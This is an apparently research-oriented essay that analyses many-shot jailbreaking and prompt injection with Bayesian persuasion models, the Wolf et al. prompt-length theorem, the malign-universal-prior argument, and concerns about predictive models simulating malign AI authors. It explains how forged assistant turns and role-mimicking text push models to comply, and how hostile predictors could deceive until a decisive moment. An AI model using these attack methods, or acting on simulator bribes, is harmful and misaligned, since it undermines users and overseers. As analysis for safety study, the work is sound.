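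With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate one. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. Half of those implicated are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between the two verdicts, and the example assumes that she then convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

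The judge reasons correctly at every step. The prosecutor gains because the unfavourable results do him no harm, since the judge would have acquitted those 40 defendants anyway. Similarly, an attacker loses little when a prompt fails.

But the judge's rationality still limits the prosecutor. Her posterior is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, which averages 0.3, the same as her prior. Because of the martingale property, a sender cannot raise this average, so if the judge convicts only at 0.5 or above, the conviction rate can be at most twice the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication with such a receiver would gain him more, even if he could say anything without penalty.

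For the two modes, this limit is very low. If the harmful mode has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the model complies only when that mode is at least as likely as the safe one, a sender can obtain compliance at most 2 times in 10,000. The limit is even lower under the two-mode formula for the attack, which has no threshold and in which the rate of harmful answers rises in proportion to the probability of the harmful mode. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains nothing on average from a receiver whose response is linear in this way.

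Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 39% and 73% of forbidden requests after 205 shots, depending on the category, and to almost none after one. The 205-shot rates are far above the ceiling for a Bayesian who understood the sender's methods and whose prior was as low as the one-shot results suggest. The comparison is imperfect because the ceiling is an average over cases in which the prior is accurate, and it assumes that the mode is settled before the attacker writes anything. Still, the gap makes it very unlikely that many-shot prompts succeed by the prosecutor's method of choosing evidence cleverly and reporting it honestly.

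The prosecutor must report what he finds, but the salesman in Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News* may hide facts about his product. He may not misstate them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him. If concealment is easy to detect and disclosure is free, the buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any withheld information is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

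Suppose, for example, that used cars have ratings from 1 to 10, equally common, and that a salesman may show a car's rating or keep quiet. If buyers took silence to mean an average car, at 5.5, he would show every rating of 6 or more. The cars with undisclosed ratings would then be those from 1 to 5, averaging 3, so he would show the fours and fives as well. The same reasoning repeats until buyers take silence to mean a rating of 1.

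In another version of Milgrom's model, the salesman reports only his most favourable information. A reader who knows this will discount the report, sometimes completely. Suppose someone takes one of the earlier coins, of which one in a hundred is biased, tosses it until he has seen twenty heads, and reports only the heads. Either kind of coin would eventually produce this report, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who knows how the tosses were selected still puts the probability that the coin is biased at 1%. A reader who assumes that the report includes every toss raises it to 97%.

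By the same reasoning, a prompt full of compliant dialogues would be nearly worthless as evidence about the assistant, because an attacker will send such dialogues whatever the assistant is really like. But only a reader who knows what the sender wants can draw this conclusion. The judge sees how the prosecutor designed his investigation, and the buyer knows that the salesman earns a commission. Little (2023), in a review of formal models of persuasion, likewise restricts the analysis to people who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule.

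A language model has this knowledge only if it learned it in training. Most transcripts in ordinary text were presumably not written to trick whoever predicts the next line, so pretraining gives a model little reason to assume a hostile author. Developers can try to teach this later by training models to treat text according to its source.

### Does the model mistake the source?

The attack may work because the model takes the invented replies for its own. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer the most direct evidence for this kind of error. They study prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, as if it came from someone with more authority. They count many-shot jailbreaking as a related case because it imitates the assistant's earlier turns.

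To measure which role a model assigns to text, researchers wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in five different role labels: system, user, assistant, tool output, and the model's private reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's activations. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels.

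When they applied the classifier to real conversations, it also responded to style. In one test, they relabelled users' messages from 200 conversations as tool output. Across four models, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text, and never more than 20% that they were tool output. It should have classified them as tool output if the labels determined how the model represented the messages internally.

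The classifier's readings also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent obey the same instruction planted in a web page, only the framing varied. The success rate was 2% in the group of attempts where the classifier scored the planted text as least like a user's message, and 70% in the group where it scored the text as most like one. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models recognise a role by features that an attacker can imitate.

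This finding is directly relevant to a many-shot prompt sent as one long user message containing written dialogues. The whole message carries the user label, but the replies in it sound like an assistant's. Anil and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar labels also support the finding, since the activity at those labels came to resemble that of the roles they stood for.

Ye and colleagues' account applies less well to an attacker who uses an API that accepts earlier turns. The invented replies then carry the assistant's real label, so their style and label agree. Even a model that read every label perfectly would attribute them to the assistant, so correcting the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured would not be enough to reveal the forgery. Ye and colleagues also did not test long many-shot prompts, and they leave open whether their account covers other families of attack.

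### Predicting a text and deciding what to do

The other reading is that the model predicts the text correctly. If an assistant has complied 200 times in a document, the best prediction is that it will comply again, whether the document is a real transcript, a short story or a forgery. In the illustration above, the reader is 99.9% sure of forgery after 128 shots and gives the harmful mode a probability of only 0.1%. But if the forger will also write the next reply, the reader should still expect it to be compliant, because someone who has invented 128 compliant replies will probably invent another.

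The 1/f cap therefore protects inferences about what the assistant is really like, but it doesn't protect predictions of how the text continues, which are all that pretraining rewards.

In a chat, the model writes the next reply, not the attacker who forged the earlier turns, so the model doesn't need to infer from those turns what it will write. A new clerk might read a file of letters in which her predecessors granted every improper request. She may rightly infer that the office is corrupt and that the next letter in the series would normally grant the next request, but it does not follow that she should write that letter. On this reading, the fault is in letting a sound inference about the document decide what the model does.

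Several results fit this reading. Learning from harmless examples follows the same kind of curve as the attack, as expected if both come from ordinary text prediction. New role labels left the exponent almost unchanged, which suggests that the pattern of the dialogue matters more than an official record of who spoke. Chat models also normally use earlier replies to decide what the assistant is like, and Ye and colleagues list setting the future persona among the purposes of past assistant text. If models didn't do this, one asked to answer formally might drop the formality after one reply.

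For the same reason, a model cannot use provenance alone to decide which examples to follow. A developer who writes sample replies to show the desired tone also invents dialogues, and the model should imitate them. General suspicion would have drawbacks too. Ye and colleagues argue that a model trained to distrust text that resembles its own reasoning must also distrust its real reasoning, unless it can tell the two apart. In the forgery calculation, f likewise applies to honest histories, so a reader who raises it learns less from turns the assistant really wrote.

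The two readings imply different responses to a prompt that truthfully states who wrote the dialogues. If the model is mistaken about the source and trusts the statement, it should go back to refusing. If it is only continuing the pattern, the statement should make little difference. The statement would have to be neutral, since a warning about an attack is also an instruction about how to behave, and it would have to reach the model through a channel that attackers cannot use. Ye and colleagues found that a plain sentence falsely claiming that some text came from the user made the models represent that text more like user text.

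On present evidence, the second reading explains more of the standard attack, and the first matters most when the dialogues are attributed to someone who didn't write them. Better information about who wrote what would address a mistake about the source, but a misplaced prediction calls for a rule of conduct that does not depend on the posterior. Under such a rule, examples may show the model which task to do and in what style, but they may not give it permission to help with something dangerous.

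Even with such a rule, the model would still have to infer from the same prompt whether a request is dangerous. An attacker who can no longer change which assistant the text portrays could try to change what the request appears to be for.

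## Two results about idealised Bayesian reasoners

Experiments on real models do not show how far an adversary could manipulate a reasoner that applied Bayes' rule without error. Theorists have studied this question in two settings. The first is a language model whose behaviour mixes good and bad, and a theorem gives the length of a prompt that can elicit the bad behaviour. The second is a predictor that starts from the universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of its data. Some researchers suspect that a few of those explanations contain adversaries.

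### A mixture with a badly behaved component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. They assume that the model's probability for any text is a weighted average of two components:

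P(text) = λ P₋(text) + (1 − λ) P₊(text)

P₋ is the badly behaved component and P₊ the well-behaved one. The weight λ, which Wolf and colleagues call α, is the prior probability of the bad component and must be above zero. As in the two-mode derivation, a prompt s multiplies the odds of the bad component by P₋(s)/P₊(s).

The theorem has two main conditions. The bad component must stay bad, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ after every prompt. It must also be distinguishable from the good one. To define this, Wolf and colleagues draw a text s of n sentences from the bad component, then draw one more sentence from it. For every n, they require that

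average of log [P₋(next sentence | s) / P₊(next sentence | s)] > β

This average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β is a lower limit on the average evidence per sentence. For any tolerance ε above zero, there is then a prompt of

(1/β) × [ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε.

The proof follows the likelihood ratio as the prompt grows. Each sentence drawn from the bad component adds more than β to the log-likelihood ratio on average, so n sentences add more than nβ. At least one text of n sentences must do as well as the average, and for that text P₊(s)/P₋(s) is below exp(−nβ). Wolf and colleagues also show that, after any prompt s, the whole model's average score differs from the bad component's by at most

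2 × [(1 − λ)/λ] × [P₊(s)/P₋(s)]

Once exp(−nβ) has fallen to λε/4, this difference is smaller than ε. Solving for n gives the length in the theorem.

The table gives the number of sentences for a few invented settings, with ε at 0.1.

| Prior weight of the bad component | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 129 | 13 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 222 | 23 | 5 |
| 1 in a trillion | 314 | 32 | 7 |

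As in the two-mode model with steady evidence, a lower prior only delays the result. Here, each ten-thousandfold reduction in the prior adds 9.2/β sentences to the prompt. Halving β doubles the total prompt length. These lengths are upper limits, so shorter prompts may work.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result in several ways. If the log-likelihood ratio does not vary too much between texts, most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad component will work, not just one. A developer who generates m replies and keeps the best adds only ln(m)/β sentences to the limit, or about one sentence for 100 replies and a β of 5. Opening instructions that encourage good behaviour lengthen the required prompt roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's good replies are also evidence against the bad component, so the adversary has to write more. This effect disappears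 if the adversary writes the replies too, as in many-shot jailbreaking.

### Numbers from a real model

No one can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to make disagreeable statements and used the original as the well-behaved component. The divergence between the two stayed above about 20 per sentence. From their experiments on Llama models, they suggest values of 5 to 20 for β and 18 to 30 for ln(1/λ), which puts λ between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. With ε at 0.1, the theorem gives a prompt length of two to seven sentences. When they fed the chat model text sampled from a badly behaved copy, it began to behave badly after about three sentences. Opening instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

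The agreement is encouraging for the theory, but a β of 20 is suspiciously large, since it makes a typical sentence about 500 million times as probable under the bad copy as under the good one. The copy learned from a dataset of short statements about a single trait, and much of the difference may come from the form of those statements, which has little to do with good or bad behaviour.

Wolf and colleagues ran the same test on the base model and found a β about five times smaller. They suggest that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from the rest. Suppose it cuts λ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million but raises β from 1 to 5. The required prompt would shrink from nine sentences to five, even though the model would misbehave a million times less often without an adversarial prompt. They offer this as a conjecture, and their evidence covers only two behaviours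 in one family of models.

### Do real models decompose this way?

Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by pointing out that training text comes from many sources, some of which show bad behaviour. We can sort the sources into two groups and write the overall distribution as a weighted sum. The conditions on the bad component are much more demanding than the mixture assumption itself, which seems harmless because any probability distribution can be written as such a sum.

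A model that rolls a hundred-sided die before each sentence, and misbehaves only when it comes up 1, will misbehave 1% of the time whatever the prompt. The theorem does not apply to it, because it has no persistently bad component of fixed weight. Its probability of producing n bad sentences in a row is 0.01ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed positive weight. The abstract's claim that prompts can bring out any behaviour with a finite probability therefore holds only within the framework. The misbehaviour has to come in runs, so that one bad sentence makes the next more likely.

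The requirement that the bad component stay bad after every prompt is also strong. A collection of badly behaved authors will include some who later apologise, and these authors would dominate the component after a prompt containing a long apology. But the proof uses the condition only for the prompt that the adversary sends, so a weaker version would probably be enough.

Distinguishability can fail if each further sentence provides less evidence, a case Wolf and colleagues allow for in an appendix. If the evidence from the nth sentence shrinks like β/n^η, with η below 1, the total still grows without limit, in the same way as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. At η = 1, the total grows only as the logarithm of n. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a β of 1, the adversary would then need a few hundred thousand sentences instead of 13. If the evidence shrinks faster still, the total has a ceiling,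 and a low enough prior keeps the model safe at any length. The total also has a ceiling for the reader who suspects that someone forged the whole prompt.

The mixture has a further consequence that researchers could test. Because the P₊ term is never negative,

P(text) ≥ λ P₋(text)

Taking logarithms shows that the model's NLL on a text of any length can exceed the bad component's by at most ln(1/λ). In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the average excess on the first sentence was about equal to their estimate of ln(1/λ), and the excess per sentence fell roughly linearly to zero after three sentences. Those excesses add up to about twice the estimated bound, so either the bad component's weight is much lower than they estimated, or the fine-tuned copy is not a component of the chat model. They acknowledge that the copy is only an approximation.

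The layout of the training data raises the same doubt. Wolf and colleagues made versions of the bad copy that separated their sentences differently. Prompts in one layout made the chat model behave badly, but prompts in the other did not, which let them use it as the well-behaved component when they measured β. If the chat model had contained the bad copy as a component, 20 units of evidence per sentence should have brought out the bad behaviour in either layout.

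There is some evidence that models represent the distinction internally. For 100 behaviours, Wolf and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell desired from undesired statements using the activations of small Llama models, with an average accuracy of about 95%. This doesn't show that the output probabilities are a weighted sum of two behaviours, and Wolf and colleagues point out that the last step of the network's calculation is not linear.

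The conclusion has other limits. It covers only the next sentence, while real harm may need several accurate pages. The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists but does not give an adversary access to the bad component, although the fine-tuned stand-in worked well enough. It also treats the prompt and the reply as one stream of text. A model that tracked where each sentence came from might assign a user's sentences nearly the same probability under both components, and β would then be close to zero. Finally, real context windows are finite, and Wolf and colleagues mention limiting prompt length as a possible safeguard. But at a β of 5, forcing an adversary to write 1,000 sentences would require a prior of about e^(−5,000) on the bad component.

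### A prior over every program

In this theorem the adversary writes the evidence. In the argument about the universal prior, the adversaries are part of the hypotheses.

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in the 1960s as an ideal starting point for prediction. Fix a programming language and measure the length of each program in bits. The prior probability of a string is

sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that print it

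Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. To predict what follows 0101, the predictor compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011. This is Bayes' rule with programs as hypotheses. The predictor is an ideal, since no computer can calculate these sums exactly.

A program's running time doesn't affect its weight, so a few lines of code that simulate a universe for billions of years still count as simple. Changing the programming language changes program lengths by only a limited amount, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

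Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that this prior is "malign", meaning that agents with their own aims could control some of the predictions based on it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length, with four premises.

Short programs can contain reasoners. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading out one cell would together take about 16 bytes. He thinks a reasonable range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the least certain part of this guess, because he allows eight bytes for it and nobody has found such a pattern.

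Some of these reasoners would want to influence whoever uses the prior. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that short programs read data from their universe and carry weight in the prior. They could control the cells that such a program reads and so influence decisions in any universe where somebody relies on the prior. They might care about the resources there, or want someone to write a program that serves their aims.

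They can simulate the world of the person making the prediction, report accurately what that person will observe, and then change the report when a decisive question comes up. Their program contains only the laws of their universe and the readout. It needs no extra code for the betrayal because they devise the plan themselves.

Their total weight may rival the truth's. This premise carries most of the argument, and it is the hardest to assess.

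### Weighing the truth against the reasoners

The true program has to describe the laws of the predictor's universe and pick out the predictor's data, such as the keys that one person presses, from everything else that happens there. Xu thinks picking out the data could take a very complicated procedure. The reasoners have an advantage because they can search only for beings who are about to make an important decision with the universal prior.

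They are still at a disadvantage, because they cannot match every possible data stream at once. If they devote a fraction 2^(−k) of their output to a particular stream, they lose k bits in the comparison with the truth. In a discussion titled *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, one participant describes how they might choose their targets. They would sample civilisations at random, find the data to which those civilisations apply Solomonoff's method, and favour the cases where corrupting the prediction is most valuable.

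The figures below are invented. In the right-hand column, the second and third rows are the price of dividing the output between targets.

| What needs describing | True program (bits) | Program with reasoners (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoners' universe and readout | 0 | 128 |
| The laws of the predictor's universe | 300 | 300 |
| The data stream within that universe | 250 | 120 |
| Total | 550 | 548 |

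The reasoners need two fewer bits in total than the true program, so they have four times its weight. If the true program could locate the data with ten fewer bits, the reasoners would have 1/256 of its weight. The argument therefore depends on a small difference between two large numbers that nobody can calculate.

Xu estimates part of the reasoners' advantage at 30 to 40 bits. This part comes from concentrating on the only cases the reasoners care about, which are important decisions (perhaps one in a thousand) made by predictors whose version of the prior favours the reasoners' universe (perhaps one in a million to one in a billion). That is not enough by itself, since even a 10-byte description of a universe takes 80 bits. The rest must come from skipping all the places that could supply data but where no one is making a prediction, such as the inside of a star. This saving could be large,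 but it seems hard to estimate reliably.

### Can the reasoners afford to lie?

An important objection comes from a theorem about prediction error. Let w be the prior weight of the true program. The universal prior is also a mixture, so the inequality used above to test the mixture of Wolf and colleagues applies here with the truth as the component:

M(data) ≥ w × P_true(data)

M is the probability the predictor assigns to the data. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of someone who knew the truth from the start. In the example, this limit is 550 bits over all the predictions the predictor will ever make, so the average extra loss over the first million predictions is at most 0.00055 bits. A predictor under hostile control most of the time could not stay within this limit.

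But the limit applies to the total error and doesn't restrict when errors occur. Suppose the reasoners in the example hold 80% of the weight and the truth holds the other 20%. If the reasoners give the true outcome no chance at a decisive moment, the predictor gives it a probability of 20%, a loss of 2.3 bits, and then permanently rules out the reasoners' program. That one disastrous answer uses less than half a per cent of the limit. Two commenters on Wyeth's (2025) essay *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagree about this point. One relies on the error bound to rule out hostile predictors. The other replies that hostile predictors can wait as long as they like, or lie about the results of options that nobody is likely to choose, so that no later observation exposes them.

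However, waiting generally makes such a simulation take longer to describe, because, as Wyeth points out, a full account must also specify when the reasoners intervene. Fewer than 2^k moments have a description shorter than k bits, so easily described moments become rarer as time passes, and the predictor should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. But description lengths grow very slowly, and Wyeth accepts that the threat could have some effect for many years, particularly around important events.

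The bound also assumes that the data come from a computable process. If people act on the predictions, later data depend on the predictor, which is not computable, so the guarantee no longer applies. These are also the cases in which reasoners would have something to gain.

Another objection is that, although the prior ignores running time, the reasoners would have to use real computing resources to simulate other worlds, and might prefer to use them in their own world. Xu replies that the resources needed are roughly fixed, while the number of universes they could influence is large, and that some universes have far more computing power than others. He adds that the task would be much harder if a decision depended on precise historical details, because the simulation would have to reproduce them.

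A predictor could instead penalise slow programs. The speed prior does this by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This adds about 100 bits for a program that runs for 10³⁰ steps, which could easily decide a comparison as close as the one in the table. But a true program that simulates a whole universe would receive a similar penalty. Xu also relays Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program can search for a good predictor and end up running one that is slower and possibly hostile.

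Some object that reasoners with opposite aims might cancel each other out, and might not try if they foresaw this. Xu answers that the simplest such universe could dominate, because a universe's weight falls exponentially with the length of its description, and that different civilisations would care about different decisions. Xu adds that a hundred equally strong groups could take turns, each acting in 1% of cases. Taking turns would require a lot of coordination between beings who cannot communicate.

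### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to think the argument was wrong, but conversations with other researchers partly changed his mind. His objection was that if the evidence favours the view that we live in a simulation, then believing it is good reasoning, and an "attack" that works by making the belief true hardly counts as an attack.

Wyeth was persuaded because the universal prior treats the data as arriving from outside the world, and its hypotheses do not assume that a physical machine inside the universe is doing the predicting. We know that any real predictor is part of its universe, so we are not surprised that its data come from a sensor and not from a dust cloud. Solomonoff's predictor does not have this assumption built in, so its hypotheses need extra bits to specify the sensor. A hypothesis with simulators who care about decision-makers explains the same fact in fewer bits.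 Wyeth compares this with reasoning from "I am a thinking being and not a rock" to a creator who wanted thinking beings. He concludes that the predictor would give the simulator hypothesis more weight than it should.

He still doubts that the argument works. The reasoners' universe must be simple, and it must evolve intelligent life by itself and fairly early, because a later moment takes more bits to specify. The inhabitants must care strongly about other universes, have a lot of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals they can hardly model. The predictor's world must be computable and preferably simple, and the predictor must be able to work out what the simulators want. Even then, Wyeth doesn't expect the reasoners to start with an overwhelming advantage, and their weight shrinks over time. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

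Wyeth's doubts seem arithmetically reasonable to me, because each requirement carries a penalty in bits and a few bits can decide the outcome.

 Each requirement may be plausible when taken alone, but the argument needs all of them together.

### Does the trouble lie in the universal prior?

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that a predictor could be exploited even if it had more ordinary beliefs and did not count bits in Solomonoff's way. He imagines an AI oracle that gives the same probability as humans do to living in a simulation. If the oracle acts on expected value, simulators could still exploit it. Many pivotal decisions will probably happen while humanity is still on or near Earth. Simulating one planet takes few resources compared with what simulators could gain from a chance to shape the future of a whole universe,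 so they could offer a great deal.

Suppose the oracle thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in a simulation whose owners will reward obedience with 1,000 units of whatever it values. Disobeying gains it one unit if the world is real. Obeying is worth 10 units on average and disobeying 0.99, so the oracle obeys even though it is 99% sure that it is not in a simulation. A better prior would help only if it made the simulation very improbable. Matolcsi's version therefore moves much of the difficulty from the oracle's beliefs to its rule for acting on them. Anyone who rejects pursuing tiny chances of huge rewards has a reason to reject this step too.

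A reviewer of Xu's essay also thinks the problem is general, requiring only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations, and enough intelligence to work out which civilisations would run simulations. Another commenter finds the scenario alien to human reasoning, because people rarely let abstract arguments about simulations override what they observe directly. That may be true of people, but it doesn't prove that an artificial reasoner would share the habit.

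### Priors that stop an agent from learning

A prior can also do lasting damage even when none of its hypotheses is an adversary. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff's prior with planning to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The prior depends on the choice of programming language, and Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes three choices that make the agent misbehave badly.

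The "dogmatic prior" makes AIXI follow any given computable policy as long as the expected reward does not fall too close to zero. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 units of reward per step from a fixed routine and assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that any departure from the routine will end all reward forever. If the hypothesis is false, a departure would bring at most 1 unit per step, so the expected value of departing is at most 0.01 units per step. This is less than 0.5, so the agent stays with its routine. Everything it then observes is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the 99% never changes.

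In the coin example, enough tosses could overcome any prior above zero. Here, the agent's belief stops it from collecting the evidence it would need. A pure predictor would not get stuck this way, because it receives data whatever it predicts.

The "indifference prior" gives every action the same expected reward for an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This happens because the reference machine scrambles the agent's actions with bits from the program, and all possible scramblings have equal weight. The effect disappears if the agent looks further ahead while the machine stays the same. A third prior, the "Gödel prior", prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from acting at all.

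These results refute the conjecture that AIXI learns to act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration can ease the problem. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. The agent with the routine would sometimes draw the 1% hypothesis, try something else and find that its rewards continue. But if the warning were true, trying something else would end its rewards permanently.

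## Does the attack confirm the idealised results, and would far more capable agents share the weakness?

Many-shot jailbreaking is a real case of an adversary shifting a reasoner's posterior by writing the evidence the reasoner sees. The adversary has very different powers in the two idealised results, the prompt-length theorem of Wolf and colleagues and the argument that the universal prior is malign, so the attack doesn't necessarily confirm both, though it may seem to.

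| | Many-shot attack | Prompt-length theorem | Malign-prior argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary controls | The prompt, including the assistant's earlier replies | The prompt | The output of some hypotheses, but not the data |
| Prior weight it needs | Any weight above zero, on the Bayesian reading | Any weight above zero | Enough to rival the true explanation |
| Effect of more data | Helps the attacker | Helps the adversary | Helps the learner wherever the hostile and true hypotheses disagree |
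| Whether the learner models the adversary | Unclear, and it may not act on what it infers | No | Yes, as one of its hypotheses |
| How failure grows | Gradually, with an NLL that roughly follows a power law | Along an S-shaped curve | Not at all until a chosen moment, then suddenly |

### Who writes the data

A Bayesian who keeps receiving data from one source comes to predict that source well. This is normally the purpose of learning, and it is why the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor can exceed that of the true program by only a fixed amount. The same guarantee holds for every component of a Bayesian mixture, including a harmful one, and an attacker can exploit it because he chooses which component the data resemble. If the harmful mode has a prior of 1 in 10,000, a Bayesian's total NLL on the dialogues can exceed that mode's own by at most 9.2 nats, however many dialogues there are.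 The Bayesian's predictions must therefore end up close to those of a harmful assistant.

The reasoners in the malign-prior argument have no such advantage, since the predictor's own world produces the data. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an essay about the malign prior, points out that whenever the hostile and correct hypotheses make different predictions about something the predictor observes, the hostile one loses weight. The commenter expects attackers to keep the two sets of predictions the same until late. Many-shot dialogues, by contrast, help the attacker because the harmful and safe modes assign them different probabilities.

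Someone attacking a chatbot also sees the reply and can try again with a longer prompt. *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes a civilisation that tries to influence other universes but never finds out whether it succeeded. It doesn't even know which events in its universe count as output. One participant imagines a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, so guessing the right one would take about 127 bits. The reply is that the civilisation can ignore the rules it cannot influence and act on many of the others at once. This dispute matters a great deal for the malign prior, but the chatbot's attacker has no comparable problem.

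*Some problems with making induction benign* also describes a case where the adversaries do write the data. Aliens build real planets, or "zoos", that resemble the worlds on which civilisations evolve, and use tiny machines to influence what people there write. A predictor on one of these planets receives hostile data. If zoos outnumber natural planets, a predictor on a natural planet has reason to expect hostile data too, even though the aliens have written nothing there. Their influence on that predictor comes entirely from its uncertainty about where it is.

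Many-shot jailbreaking therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the universal prior is malign. That question depends on the lengths of programs, which can't be inferred from a chatbot's answers. A trained network also has limited computing power, unlike Solomonoff's predictor. In the discussion *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant agrees that a hostile hypothesis would have to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor containing it, but argues that such differences in efficiency are common between algorithms for the same problem.

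### How closely the attack fits the theorem

The attack has the structure the theorem describes, but the numbers fit much less well. As in the theorem, the adversary writes the prompt, the bad behaviour starts out rare, and more text makes it more likely.

Wolf and colleagues show that the model's behaviour should deteriorate along an S-shaped curve centred at ln(1/λ)/β sentences, where λ is the prior weight of the bad component and β is the evidence per sentence. In an appendix, they calculate how long a prompt drawn at random from the bad component must be to work with a given probability. With the values they measured for a disagreeable copy of Llama 2, nine out of ten prompts should work once they are longer than about five sentences. Claude 2.0, however, resisted prompts containing five whole dialogues, and more than half of the requests about violence still failed after 205.

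This doesn't refute the theorem. The many-shot dialogues came from a separate model that followed instructions but had no harmlessness training, not from a bad component of Claude 2.0. The values of λ and β for Claude 2.0 are also unknown. But if anyone can choose those values after seeing the results, hardly any success rate could contradict the theorem.

A more informative test is to compare models that differ in how strongly they resist the request without examples. When ln(1/λ) is large, the theorem's prompt length is roughly proportional to it, and ln(1/λ) is about equal to the NLL of bad behaviour with no examples. Doubling that NLL should therefore roughly double the length. Under a power law with no floor, the number of shots needed to reach a target NLL is

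n = (C / target)^(1/α)

so doubling the starting height C multiplies the number of shots by 2^(1/α).

| Exponent α | Increase in shots when C doubles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times |

The two agree only when the exponent is 1. For long answers to forbidden requests, the measured exponent was at most about 0.1, so extra resistance at the start could delay the attack far more than the theorem implies. The last row is not a forecast, because the NLL of a long answer depends on both its exact wording and whether the model complies. Still, a developer with several versions of one model could check which relation holds. Slower growth is consistent with the theorem if the evidence per sentence declines, but the rate of decline would then need an explanation.

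### A predictor that suspects a hostile author

The nearest link between the attack and the malign prior is a worry that Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues raise in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They consider an advanced language model that predicts what text would appear in its training data, and they call the process that collected those data the model's "cameras". Given a prompt, such a model infers what state of the world would most likely have produced the text, including who wrote it, and then predicts what the cameras would record next.

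As AI systems improve, an impressive text becomes more likely to have an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely the work of brilliant human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a computer. They also gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the title "The future of AI". The model wrote a short article and ended it by attributing it to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author before the model wrote the article, it answered "Sophia". This suggests that the model may have changed its guess after reading its own prose, although its fine-tuning may also have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

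An AI author is not necessarily hostile, but danger arises when somebody asks for a text that people are very unlikely to write, such as a complete solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe. The model may assign a higher probability to a malign superintelligence having written the text to manipulate its readers, and it would then continue with its best guess at what that author would write. This could happen even if its training data contained no such text. The model need not be superintelligent itself to be dangerous, since even a human expert who tried hard to imitate a malign superintelligence would be a dangerous adviser.

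This worry can be put in the form of Bayes' rule. Let b be the model's prior probability that a malign superintelligence already exists, and suppose that it would certainly fake the text in the prompt. If the text would appear in a world without such an AI with probability p, then

P(malign AI | text) = b / [b + (1 − b) p]

If b is 1 in 1,000, the posterior is 1% when p is 1 in 10, 50% when p is 1 in 1,000, and 99.9% when p is 1 in a million. Adding more text to the prompt cannot rule out the hostile author, because an AI that can fake anything can fake the addition too. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model's prior for such an AI limits how improbable the text in a prompt can safely be.

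The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would fake this particular text. If it would do so only one time in a thousand, the text must be a thousand times less probable in an ordinary world to arouse the same suspicion. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They expect a superintelligence to know what people will put in their prompts, which seems a lot to assume, since the agent may have other priorities.

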